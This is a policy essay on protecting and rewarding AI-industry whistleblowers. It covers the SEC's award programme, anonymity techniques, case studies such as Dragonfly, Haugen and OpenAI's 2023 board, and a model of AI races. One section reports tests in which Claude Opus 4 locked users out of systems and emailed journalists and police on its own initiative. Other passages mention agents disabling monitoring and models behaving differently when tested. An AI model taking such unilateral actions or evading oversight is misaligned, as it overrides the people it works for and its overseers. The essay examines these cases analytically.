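| 5% | about 68 | 30% |
| 10% | 115 | 17% |
| 20% | 210 | 10% |

Opening even a few inquiries without a report helps a lot, but strong protection has serious drawbacks. If the authority investigates 10% of unreported companies each year, they receive more than four-fifths of its inquiries. The authority also ignores 60% of its reports, which would be hard to defend if one of them concerned a model that could help someone make a weapon. It could act on every report and still keep the share of inquiries that follow a report at 17%, but only by investigating a quarter of unreported companies each year.

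An AI office could inspect every frontier developer each year because there are only a handful of them, which a securities regulator with thousands of firms to watch could not do. If companies expect these inspections anyway, an inspection won't by itself reveal that someone has reported them. The questions could still expose the source, however. If a routine inspection begins with a request for one particular file, the company will know that someone reported it. The office would do better to ask every developer for all its hacking tests from the past six months.

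Chassang and three co-authors later tried a related idea with a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer. Workers answered phone surveys about harassment by their supervisors, and the survey software recorded a random share of answers as complaints whatever the worker had said, so a recorded complaint did not show that the worker had actually complained. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, and reports of threatening behaviour rose by 45%. This is good evidence that such cover makes people more willing to speak. But many workers could have complained about the same supervisor, whereas a hidden model may have only five possible witnesses.

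When inquiries are random, a vindictive manager who can't tell who talked may punish someone who didn't, so the method works best alongside laws that heavily penalize retaliation.

### Paying people who report

An office can also pay its sources for the risk they take. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays 10–30% of the money it collects to people whose original information leads to more than $1 million in penalties. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year, an average of about $1.25 million. One whistleblower in the report had identified key witnesses and documents and saved the staff a lot of time, but received nothing because the agency had not collected any money when it made the award.

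No award scheme like the SEC's covers AI safety, and awards based on current AI penalties would be too small to make up for what a whistleblower can lose. The largest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. At the SEC's top rate of 30 per cent, the award would be $300,000, far less than the roughly $2 million that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. Even that award would be unavailable under the SEC's rules, which require a penalty of more than $1 million. An award of $2 million would require a fine of about $6.7 million. If only one report in ten led to payment, the fine would have to be about $67 million for the average award per report to reach $2 million.

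The theory of rewards points the same way. Givati (2017), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, asks what is the smallest reward that will deter a company from breaking the law. It depends on three things:

- what the company gains by the violation, compared with the penalty;
- what reporting costs the whistleblower personally;
- how likely a report is to succeed.

The reward should be larger the more a whistleblower stands to lose, so Givati suggests paying young employees of a start-up more than car workers about to retire. It should also be larger if true reports often fail, because otherwise people won't report. A minor violation may call for a larger reward than a serious one, because the legal penalty is usually lower and the chance of being caught must therefore be higher to deter the company.

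All three factors are unfavorable in AI. A developer might gain billions of dollars by hiding a capability, its staff have unusually lucrative careers to lose, and an official may not understand a true report. The reward can't just be raised to compensate. Beri and Baker explain that it must stay below the penalty, or the company and the whistleblower could collude, collect the reward, pay the fine and split the difference. With fines capped at $1 million, no percentage of the fine would be a large enough reward. Lawmakers who want rewards to work for AI would have to raise the penalties first.

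Beri and Baker respond to the usual objection that rewards attract false reports by arguing that the number of false reports matters less than how many succeed. If false accusations often led to fines, a company would expect to be fined whether or not it obeyed the law, and would have less reason to obey it. Givati (2016), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, finds that paying whistleblowers is a better use of public money than hiring investigators when the risk of a false report is small. That condition is harder to meet for AI than for fraud, where investigators can check accounts. A claim that a model can deceive its overseers may take weeks of expert work to confirm or refute, so an AI office probably needs good investigators before it offers large rewards.

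The economic model in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* combines rewards with penalties for lying. Where retaliation is severe, both need to be larger, and the scheme does not work if courts are imprecise. Heavy penalties would be risky in AI, because an engineer might fear that a court would treat an honest misreading of an ambiguous test as a lie. The SEC has a gentler method, which is to bar people who make three or more frivolous award claims. It barred five in fiscal 2025.

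Rewards might also weaken moral motives, if people who would have spoken up because it was right come to see reporting as a transaction or worry that others will. Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence on this as conflicting. They also cite a study of drug-industry whistleblowers who stood to receive 15–25% of the money the government recovered, but named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons. People may describe their own motives too favorably, but the finding suggests that a large reward and a moral motive can coexist. In Beri and Baker's own cases, money was a motive for 27% of the whistleblowers and possibly the only motive for one, Harry Markopolos.

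In a model by Iwasaki (2025), modest rewards for outside tips make employees more likely to report a problem inside the company, but larger rewards make them less likely to, until nobody does. Iwasaki treats internal reports as a way to prevent harm and outside reports as a way to deter it, so the best reward balances the two. Prevention deserves extra weight where a mistake could be irreversible, which is a reason not to make outside rewards so large that an engineer skips an internal warning that could stop a training run that night. The SEC addresses this by allowing a higher award percentage for people who used their company's own reporting system, and by cutting awards for those who waited too long.

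Rewards look much more promising for exposing AI chip smuggling. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have evaded the rules from the start. Beri and Baker suggest that a whistleblower programme could bring cases to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines in such cases. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

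Rewards work well for smuggling because it breaks a clear rule and leaves evidence such as invoices, shipping records and serial numbers. Fines can also reach twice the value of the transaction, so a $50 million shipment could bring a $100 million fine and a $10–30 million reward, more than most people's equity is worth.

### What an insider can show without leaking something dangerous

Some of the best evidence about AI should never go into a government inbox. Full transcripts of a model breaking into well-defended networks would convince most experts, but they would also contain working attacks and probably flaws that nobody has fixed. A risk assessor could instead give the name and date of the test, the success rate, the number of attempts, who received the results and where the company keeps them. The office can then use its legal powers to demand the results and arrange to read them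 securely.

The assessor may worry that the company will edit the report before the office sees it. He could send the office a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string of characters calculated from its contents. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but if anyone changes a single word, the hash will change. However, companies also revise documents for innocent reasons, and calculating the hash on a work laptop may leave a record. The office also has to find out whether the company has handed over everything, perhaps by sampling records at random as METR did at OpenAI.

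Sometimes the danger is part of the trade secret, as in the dispute over GPT-6 Astra's design. The insider should then name the component that raises the concern and let a reviewer inspect the details at the company.

The person who checks a claim has to be technically competent. A report that a model "broke into 9 out of 10 networks" could be alarming or trivial, depending on whether the networks had defenders, whether a person helped and whether the testers gave the model a password. A lawyer might not know to ask about these details. A specialist could also recognise an evasive answer, such as a company reporting results for the version with safeguards when the insider was talking about the version without them.

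The US government has such specialists at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. But officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The White House has its own relationships with the developers, so a source might reasonably ask who else would see a report to the centre. An office that borrows experts from another agency should settle who will see tips before it accepts any.

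### What the SEC's numbers mean

The SEC received 24,980 tips and made 47 awards in fiscal 2024, or about one award for every 530 tips. That ratio makes the tips look worse than they were, because the SEC has since revealed that two people sent more than 14,000 of them, leaving about 11,000 from everyone else. Awards also lag behind tips, because a case has to finish first. A true tip earns nothing if the penalty is too small, the staff already had the information or the tipster never files a claim.

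Beri and Baker cite critics who estimate that only 30–50 people sift the tips. Even without the two prolific senders, each person would have 220 to 370 tips a year to review. Missing a true tip also does harm beyond that one case, because people stop reporting to an office that doesn't respond.

An AI office would have far fewer insiders to hear from, but each tip might take much longer to check. It would also hear from members of the public who had unsettling conversations with chatbots. Anyone can now use AI to write a long, plausible complaint, so the office could not judge a tip by how well it is written.

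### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

An insider can be sincere and well placed and still raise an alarm that most experts reject. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was checking the unreleased conversational model LaMDA for discriminatory language when he came to believe that it was sentient. In April 2022 he sent a document making the case to executives, who investigated and dismissed it. He then tried to find a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a congressional committee's staff. Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality. The Washington Post published his story in June, and he posted a transcript of conversations with LaMDA. Google fired him in July.

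Most AI researchers thought the transcript proved very little. LaMDA was trained on an enormous amount of human writing and conversation, so suitable questions would produce fluent answers about its feelings whether or not it had any. Lemoine had also edited the conversations for readability. A competent reviewer would have asked for the raw logs, then tested whether opposite questions produced equally fluent claims that LaMDA was a machine with no feelings.

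Lemoine had first-hand access, an apparently moral motive and a record of going to his managers first. These signs make a whistleblower credible, but they did not help show whether his claim was true. A reporting office can use them to judge whether someone is honest, but it also has to check whether the evidence would look any different if the claim were false. A log showing that an agent disabled its monitoring passes that test easily, because an agent that had left the monitoring alone would not have produced it.

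### Company hotlines and published policies

Most employees with a concern will first encounter their company's own reporting channel. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the public row over its restrictive agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises the policy as general and short on specific guarantees. It also points out a conflict of interest, because reports go through the legal team that would defend the company against them. Anthropic was the second major developer to publish a policy, which Transformer expected in December 2025. In its October 2024 scaling policy, which sets out its safety commitments, Anthropic had already promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to the officer in charge of that policy.

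An internal channel is still worth having because it can reach somebody able to stop a test within the hour, without confidential information leaving the company. It also helps the company avoid leaks to the press. Transformer's writer, who worked on the Snowden documents for The Guardian, has found that sources usually approach a journalist only after trying and failing to use an official channel.

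Employees can't tell whether a reporting channel works. Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports insiders at AI companies, wants developers to publish how many reports they receive and what happened to them. OpenAI had not committed to this when Transformer published its article. The figures would be hard to interpret, because a company with no reports might have no problems or might have staff too afraid to report them. But if a company published figures showing that its channel had received 40 reports and led to changes in 15 cases, an engineer would have a reason to try it.

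### Advice before reporting

An engineer who isn't sure whether what she has seen is dangerous may want an independent opinion before she tells anyone in authority. Koch's group runs a free service for this, called Third Opinion. An insider anonymously sends a question that contains no confidential information, and the group finds independent experts to answer it. For example, the engineer could ask, without naming the model or the company, how worrying it is when a model behaves differently after it detects that it is being tested.

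A service that lets insiders put questions to outside experts can catch a mistake before it ruins a career, and Lemoine might have benefited from something like it. But the experts know only what the insider tells them. An insider who gives too little detail will get an answer too general to use, while one who gives too much may breach her contract. The service also can't investigate anything. Beri and Baker recommend that an official whistleblower office have its own advice body, which could look at the evidence if the law allowed people to show it.

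Koch told Transformer that one AI company had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign asking developers to publish details of their internal channels. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

Other groups try to reduce the risk of speaking out alone. Psst, a nonprofit co-founded by Amber Scorah, lets insiders store what they know in encrypted form and can connect people who raise similar concerns. Two employees who come forward together support each other's accounts, and their employer finds it harder to treat either as a lone troublemaker.

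### Outside evaluators under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an external auditor or evaluator check it independently, and have an independent board committee oversee both sets of reports.

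The accord originally had no dates. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a board committee meeting by then. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

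A permanent auditor could give a whistleblower the cover that Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend. If auditors ask about every model every month, a question about the hidden one doesn't mean anybody talked. An employee could mention a concern during an ordinary interview, and the auditor could follow up weeks later among a dozen other requests. An auditor would also have the technical skill that a state attorney general's office may lack.

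The accord doesn't secure any of this. According to Mondaq, it carries no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge, names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they must test. The company chooses the auditor, whose reports go to the company's board. None of the four commitments protects an employee who talks to the auditor. Koch points out in a co-written opinion piece that OpenAI's October dismissals came two days after its president, Greg Brockman, signed. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, they give employees cause to be guarded with an auditor. The companies could easily write rules on what staff may tell auditors and promise that auditors will not pass on names.

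### AI systems as reporters

An AI agent that reads a company's files might find wrongdoing before any employee does, and in tests some agents have reported it. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police when testers gave it broad access, evidence of serious fraud and an instruction to act boldly. Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, found that the rate of reporting varied widely between families of models. It rose when the instructions urged the agent to act morally, and fell when the agent had a harder task or more obvious alternatives. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that Claude could in principle report severe misconduct to outsiders after exhausting other options. For now it wants Claude to rule this out, because Claude's judgement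 isn't good enough, mistakes could be serious and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still object or refuse to help, and should tell the people it works for if another AI goes rogue. This caution is sensible because a popular model has so many conversations. If it had 100 million a day and sent a false report in one out of every million, it would send 36,500 a year, more than three times the number of tips the SEC received in 2024, excluding those from the two people who sent the most.

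## What changed after insiders spoke up

In the first ten years of its whistleblower programme, the SEC received more than 52,000 tips, collected almost $5 billion and paid 214 people. These totals don't prove that companies now commit less fraud, as an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, points out. Economists have found better ways to study the effects of tips on corporate and medical fraud. For AI there are only individual cases, and most of them are open to more than one interpretation.

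### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied shareholder lawsuits against US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They excluded weak suits, including any that a judge had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004, among them Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles per case and credited whoever had started the exposure. They did not credit Sherron Watkins, usually called the Enron whistleblower, because the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal had begun exposing the fraud before she did.

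Employees uncovered 17% of the frauds, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. The employees' share is less than half the 40% that Ganz and Koch cite for whistleblowers. One reason may be that this method credits the reporter when an employee secretly tips one off. The exposures seem to have been news to investors, since share prices fell by about 20% in the two days around each one.

Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute the gap to financial rewards. Healthcare companies bill the government, and under the False Claims Act a person who exposes fraud against the government can keep 15–30% of the money recovered. The successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million each on average. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that Congress's 2002 protection of corporate employees against retaliation had any effect. Their data covered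 only two years after that law, so this result isn't conclusive. It is still discouraging for AI, where the new whistleblower laws offer protection but no rewards.

### What whistleblowers add to an investigation

In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) compared cases with and without a whistleblower in which the government had already taken action. They used 934 complaints employees filed with a federal labour agency between 2002 and 2010. According to ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017), the estimated penalty for a firm was $30.5 million with a whistleblower and $8.7 million without. Prison sentences were 41.9 months with a whistleblower and 22.5 months without. Regulators also began proceedings sooner when there was a whistleblower.

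Some of this gap may not be due to what whistleblowers contributed, because a bigger fraud probably has more witnesses and also brings a heavier sentence. Of the 148 whistleblowers in the sample, 135 came forward after regulators had started asking questions, so most of them helped prove a case that someone else had opened. If the European Commission opens its reported investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, its staff will need similar help, including someone to tell them which logs to request.

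### Ten dollars saved for every dollar recovered

*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) came closest to measuring whether whistleblowing left the public better off. The study covers Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for people over 65 and disabled people. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf when companies overbill Medicare. Leder-Luis examined the four largest groups of these lawsuits that could be tracked in the payment data, which settled for $1.9 billion in total.

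To estimate what would have happened without the lawsuits, Leder-Luis mostly used a weighted mix of other kinds of Medicare spending that had once risen just as steeply but that no whistleblower had targeted. Over five years, spending on the disputed treatments was $18.9 billion lower than this comparison. In the largest group of lawsuits, hospitals had allegedly manipulated their cost reports to collect extra payments for unusually expensive patients. Medicare was spending about $500 million a month on these payments when a whistleblower sued the hospital chain Tenet in 2002, and the payments then fell by more than half. Tenet settled for $788 million, which Medicare's lower spending matched in about three months. However, Medicare also tightened its payment formula in 2003, so it is hard to know how much of the drop the lawsuit caused.

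Leder-Luis subtracted what Medicare spent on substitute care from the savings. For example, the maker of a spinal surgery kit had allegedly encouraged hospitals to admit patients overnight, which cost Medicare $6,000–11,000, when they could have had same-day surgery for $500–2,000. Stopping the overnight stays saved only the difference, because the patients still had their operations.

These four groups account for about 7% of the money from healthcare settlements, and the typical lawsuit is much smaller. Only 35.7% of the 3,269 healthcare suits in the data recovered anything. Not all the deterred spending was clearly bad. One group of suits was about doctors giving Botox for headaches, and US regulators approved Botox for migraines after the settlement.

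### What AI cases lack

In Leder-Luis's model, a whistleblower and a lawyer will sue if the expected reward is greater than their costs. The expected reward is the chance of winning times the whistleblower's share times the money recovered. With the median healthcare settlement of $1.5 million, a 36% chance of winning and a 20% share, it is about $108,000. When a developer hides a dangerous capability, the government usually hasn't overpaid for anything, so there is no money to recover and the suit isn't worth bringing, however good the evidence is.

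Overbilling is also plainly illegal, and a court can make the company repay three times the amount. A hospital that breaks its settlement can lose its right to treat Medicare patients. A developer that hides a capability may not have broken any law, and the fines under SB 53 are small. Finally, Medicare keeps a record of every bill, so researchers can see what happened after a lawsuit, but they have no such record of the training runs that companies decided not to start.

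### Google's censored search engine

In 2018 some Google staff were secretly building Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would have hidden results on subjects like human rights, democracy and peaceful protest. Someone leaked documents to The Intercept, which revealed the project in August. According to *Jack Poulson*, a case study by Karl Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative, most Google employees first heard of Dragonfly from its reporting.

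Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, learned that his work on search could have gone into Google's Dragonfly project without his knowledge. He spent about a month asking managers where the company's ethical limits lay, and then resigned. In September he wrote to senators that some employees may have "actively subverted" an internal privacy review, according to The Intercept (2018). Two days later Google's chief privacy officer answered questions about Dragonfly at a Senate hearing. More than 1,400 employees signed a petition against the project.

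The immediate cause of Dragonfly's end was an internal dispute over data. Its engineers had been studying data from 265.com, a website based in Beijing, to decide what to block. Members of Google's privacy team complained that nobody had told them about this, and Google cut off the data. TechNode's *Google’s secret China project “effectively ended” after internal confrontation* (2018) describes the data as critical to the search engine. By December Google had moved several groups of engineers to other work, and in July 2019 an executive told the Senate that the company had terminated Dragonfly.

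Google always maintained that the project was exploratory and nowhere near a launch. If so, it might have ended without the leak, and the Chinese government might never have approved it anyway. But a memo by an engineer on the project described it as much further along, and Google's personnel department ordered employees who had opened the memo to delete it. The leak probably ended the project, because the privacy staff had the standing to object but couldn't object to a project they didn't know about. They may have first learned of it from the press.

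### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied internal research showing that the company knew its products were harming some users. In 2021 she gave it to the SEC, Congress and The Wall Street Journal. That September, Facebook paused work on a version of Instagram for children.

According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Haugen's testimony directly shaped the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. This is hard to accept in full, because the European Commission had proposed its act in December 2020 and the British government had published a draft in May 2021, months before Haugen was publicly known. Europe and Britain would almost certainly have passed some law on social media without her. But she testified to both parliaments while they were working on the texts, so she may have changed what the laws required or how quickly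 they passed. Insiders can influence a bill that legislators are already drafting far more easily than they can persuade legislators to write one.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The people who reported on Sam Altman in 2023 took the route De George would recommend by bringing evidence to the board. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, executives had collected dozens of examples of alleged lies by Altman, with screenshots. In one, he allegedly told the board that the legal department had approved the model GPT-4 Turbo, but the company's lawyer denied this. The directors also had not known that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund.

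Another complaint concerned a test of GPT-4 that Microsoft had reportedly run in India before the model's public release, without approval from the committee meant to check its safety. In Hagey's account, an employee told a director about the test in a hallway after a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. The disclosure came too late to affect the test, and GPT-4 was on sale by March 2023. The disclosure's only known effect was to add to the directors' distrust of Altman.

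On 17 November OpenAI's board fired Altman. It had the legal power to do so, and it believed the people who had come forward. But nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

The board may never have had real power over a company whose staff and main investor could walk away, or it may have handled the dismissal badly. The directors said only that Altman had not been consistently candid, and the details took 16 months to become public, so employees had to choose between a popular chief executive and an accusation they couldn't examine. Publishing the screenshots might have persuaded some employees, but it would also have exposed the executives who took them. In either case, the usefulness of a report to the board depended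 on whether the board could win the staff's support.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, reported what his colleagues believed but revealed no documents or hidden projects. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he said executives and senior researchers used sensible language with the press but expressed fear in private. He told WIRED that people at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". He also said current models couldn't cause human extinction, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor.

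Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, quickly took the unusual step of saying in public that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10% and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher at the company, agreed. Because both men still ran safety teams there, their agreement made it much harder for outsiders to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled recent hire.

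His post had more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026) complained that he had failed to tell the public what to do about it. This is a little unfair, since he asked for coordination between companies and suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. But his readers couldn't bring about either one, and he had no bill or agency to point them to.

On 5 October Coxon told the New York City Council that the AI companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes" (Jamaica Observer, *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower*, 2026). A city council can do little about how a company in San Francisco trains its models. Congress has more power and has been more active since the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new bipartisan AI safety caucus and cites reports that Lori Trahan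 is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws and requires audits when AI systems help to build their successors.

Some of these changes may not be due to Coxon, because other events came first. Trahan had introduced the bill in July. Reuters had published the German wiki story four days before Coxon resigned, and that story seems a more likely cause of the Democrats' plans to investigate how companies disclose safety incidents. Industry leaders had also spoken up before September. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed a statement in July saying that the world might need the option of buying time. Coxon's clearest effect was on what serving employees were willing to say under their own names. He may also have moved public opinion, but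 there was so much other news at the time that no poll could isolate his effect.

Company statements are a poor measure of change. In September Amodei wrote that AI systems improving themselves "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". The podcaster Rob Wiblin has since criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating. Under it, the government could stop a training run only by convincing a federal court that catastrophe was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrode state laws. Wiblin thinks that, even with this change, states would have no power to halt a developer.

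### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's 22 cases

The Initiative has made the only systematic attempt to collect such cases. It found more than 70 in AI and technology and has published 22, covering six named people and 16 anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026. It reports that all six named cases had some impact on the company and that two influenced new laws. Poulson and Haugen are two of the six, and the table lists the other four.

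| Insider | What they reported | What changed | Would it have changed anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | An exit agreement that barred criticism | OpenAI released former staff from it; his case helped the argument for SB 53 | The agreement, probably not soon; the law, unknown |
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | Managers who blocked her research on the risks of language models | Google reorganised its AI ethics work | Unknown |
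| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla, from 2021 | Safety hazards, including in the Autopilot driving system | Tesla recalled 2 million vehicles | Possibly, since US regulators opened their own inquiry in 2021 |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft, 2024 | An image generator that produced violent and sexualised pictures | Microsoft updated some safety features and kept the product on sale | Possibly, since any user could find the same pictures |

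AIWI counts public or regulatory scrutiny as "impact on the company," though a company can endure scrutiny without changing anything. It also calls the effectiveness of the changes uncertain. The evidence is one-sided because AIWI asked the whistleblowers to review their case studies but did not contact the companies. AIWI credits Kokotajlo's case with directly influencing SB 53 on one page, but says on another that the direct link is unknown.

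Even with a stricter definition, six successes out of six known cases wouldn't show how often speaking up works. Suppose 100 insiders at technology companies raise a concern. Six of them change something and appear in the newspapers, while managers ignore the other 94, who go back to work or quietly leave. Anyone who later collects the known cases will find only the six successes. Beri and Baker's 30 cases have the same flaw. They tried to compensate by recording what they could about colleagues who had kept quiet, but found too little to publish.

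Leder-Luis could calculate a success rate because every whistleblower under the False Claims Act has to file a lawsuit, and the Justice Department keeps a list of the lawsuits that fail. An AI regulator could allow the same calculation by publishing the figures on reports and outcomes that Koch wants from companies. New York's attorney general, who began asking AI workers for tips in September, is well placed to start.

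The anonymous cases may be a better guide, since they include some that led to no change. For about ten of the 16, AIWI's entry lists only news coverage, debate or questions from politicians. For example, eight people told the Financial Times in 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on its main models from months to days. METR supported their account and members of Congress took an interest, but AIWI doesn't record OpenAI lengthening the tests afterward.

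### What the successful disclosures had in common

A few months after OpenAI's shortened safety tests came to light, a Meta employee gave Reuters an internal document of about 200 pages that allowed chatbots to talk to children in romantic or sensual ways. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it. Forty-four state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. Meta could not deny the policy, almost nobody would defend it, and changing it required little sacrifice from the company. By contrast, longer safety tests would have delayed OpenAI's products, and people can reasonably disagree about how long a test needs to be.

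In the other cases where something clearly changed, someone already had the authority to act on the specific thing reported. Google's privacy team could object to the use of search data, and American regulators could press Tesla for a recall. Coxon was warning about systems that don't exist yet, and no official has the job of stopping them.

Wiblin thinks insiders have another source of power, because companies fear losing staff who decide they are working for the bad guys. He calls the record of outside and inside pressure remarkable given how little effort went into it. Dragonfly is evidence for his view, since at least six other employees reportedly quit over it and more than 1,400 protested. But staff can use the same power against a whistleblower. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees threatened to resign in support of Sam Altman, whom the board's informants had accused. They also had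 money at stake, because a planned share sale depended on the company staying intact. Staff pressure helps an insider whose colleagues agree that something is wrong, and it will probably be weakest when the hidden activity is making them all rich.

### Project Maven and the displacement problem

Project Maven was a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's part in it became widely known in 2018, thousands of employees objected, and the company decided not to renew its contract. The protest succeeded in ending Google's involvement, but the programme continued. Poulson later found in federal contract records that Amazon and Microsoft had won military contracts worth $50 million when Google pulled out.

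They might have won some of that work anyway, so the $50 million is not an exact measure of what moved, but the Pentagon still wanted the software and other companies could supply it. Stopping fraud rarely shifts spending this way. When a hospital stops overbilling Medicare, the government has no need to replace the false charges. Where some of the spending did move, as with the spinal operations, Leder-Luis could measure it and subtract it from the total. Nobody has done this for AI, so a list of projects that companies dropped will overstate what disclosure achieved.

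The same thing could happen with more recent military work. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a $200 million contract. AIWI notes that xAI had agreed to "all lawful use". If unhappy engineers had persuaded Anthropic to walk away, the Pentagon would already have had another supplier with fewer restrictions.

People at frontier developers use this reasoning to justify their own work. Coxon says Anthropic's staff understand the dangers but believe they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. The argument is strong when several companies could do the same job within months, but weaker when only one has the capability, because stopping that company gains at least the time rivals need to catch up. The argument also doesn't apply to some dangers. If an insider reports that a company's test environment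 is connected to the internet, fixing it doesn't cause the same fault at another company.

Dragonfly falls somewhere between these cases. People in China already had censored search engines such as Baidu, so no American rival had to replace Google's. Searches in China were no freer after Google dropped the project, but Google didn't help to monitor them.

After the Maven protest, Google wrote AI principles to settle the dispute, including a promise not to build surveillance tools that violate international norms. Poulson later quoted that promise in his letter resigning over Dragonfly.

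## When revealing a capability makes rivals race or governments overreact

After the Project Maven protest, the work went to other suppliers. A disclosure can have a worse result than that, even if every fact in it is right, because the news changes how other people behave. A competitor may hurry to match the capability it has read about, or an official may respond with far more force than the danger calls for.

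### Two teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety always builds the AI first. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, the AI works with 80% probability and causes a disaster with 20% probability.

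Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others do.

If there are two teams, with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, even its own, both take full precautions. If one of them cut its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning would rise by half a percentage point, a gain of 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it would now run an extra 1% risk of disaster, a loss of 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team benefits from cutting corners and the risk of disaster is zero. Armstrong and colleagues thought teams' ignorance of their own capability was close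 to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, it sets its safety at half its capability, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones. The average risk of disaster is 33%.

If both teams know both capabilities, the risk of disaster depends on the gap between them. Suppose the capabilities are 1.6 and 1.4. The weaker team would lose if both were careful, and it considers losing as bad as a disaster, so it drops all precautions and scores 1.4. The leader has to match that score, so its safety level can be at most 0.2. The risk of disaster is therefore 80%, compared with 20% if the same teams had kept their capabilities private.

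If the weaker team's capability were only 0.3, the leader could take full precautions and still win, and publicity would cut the risk from 20% to zero. With these settings, publicity makes a race more dangerous if the weaker team has more than half the leader's capability, and safer if it has less. The two cases are equally common, but publicity still raises the average risk to 42%, because a leader with a lead of 1 already takes full precautions, and a lead of 1.5 can't make it any safer.

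The table gives the risk of disaster for other settings, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners, since dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. Publicity lowers the risk when µ is 0.5 and the teams are only mildly hostile. With five hostile teams, the race is already so dangerous that publicity raises the risk by only half a percentage point.

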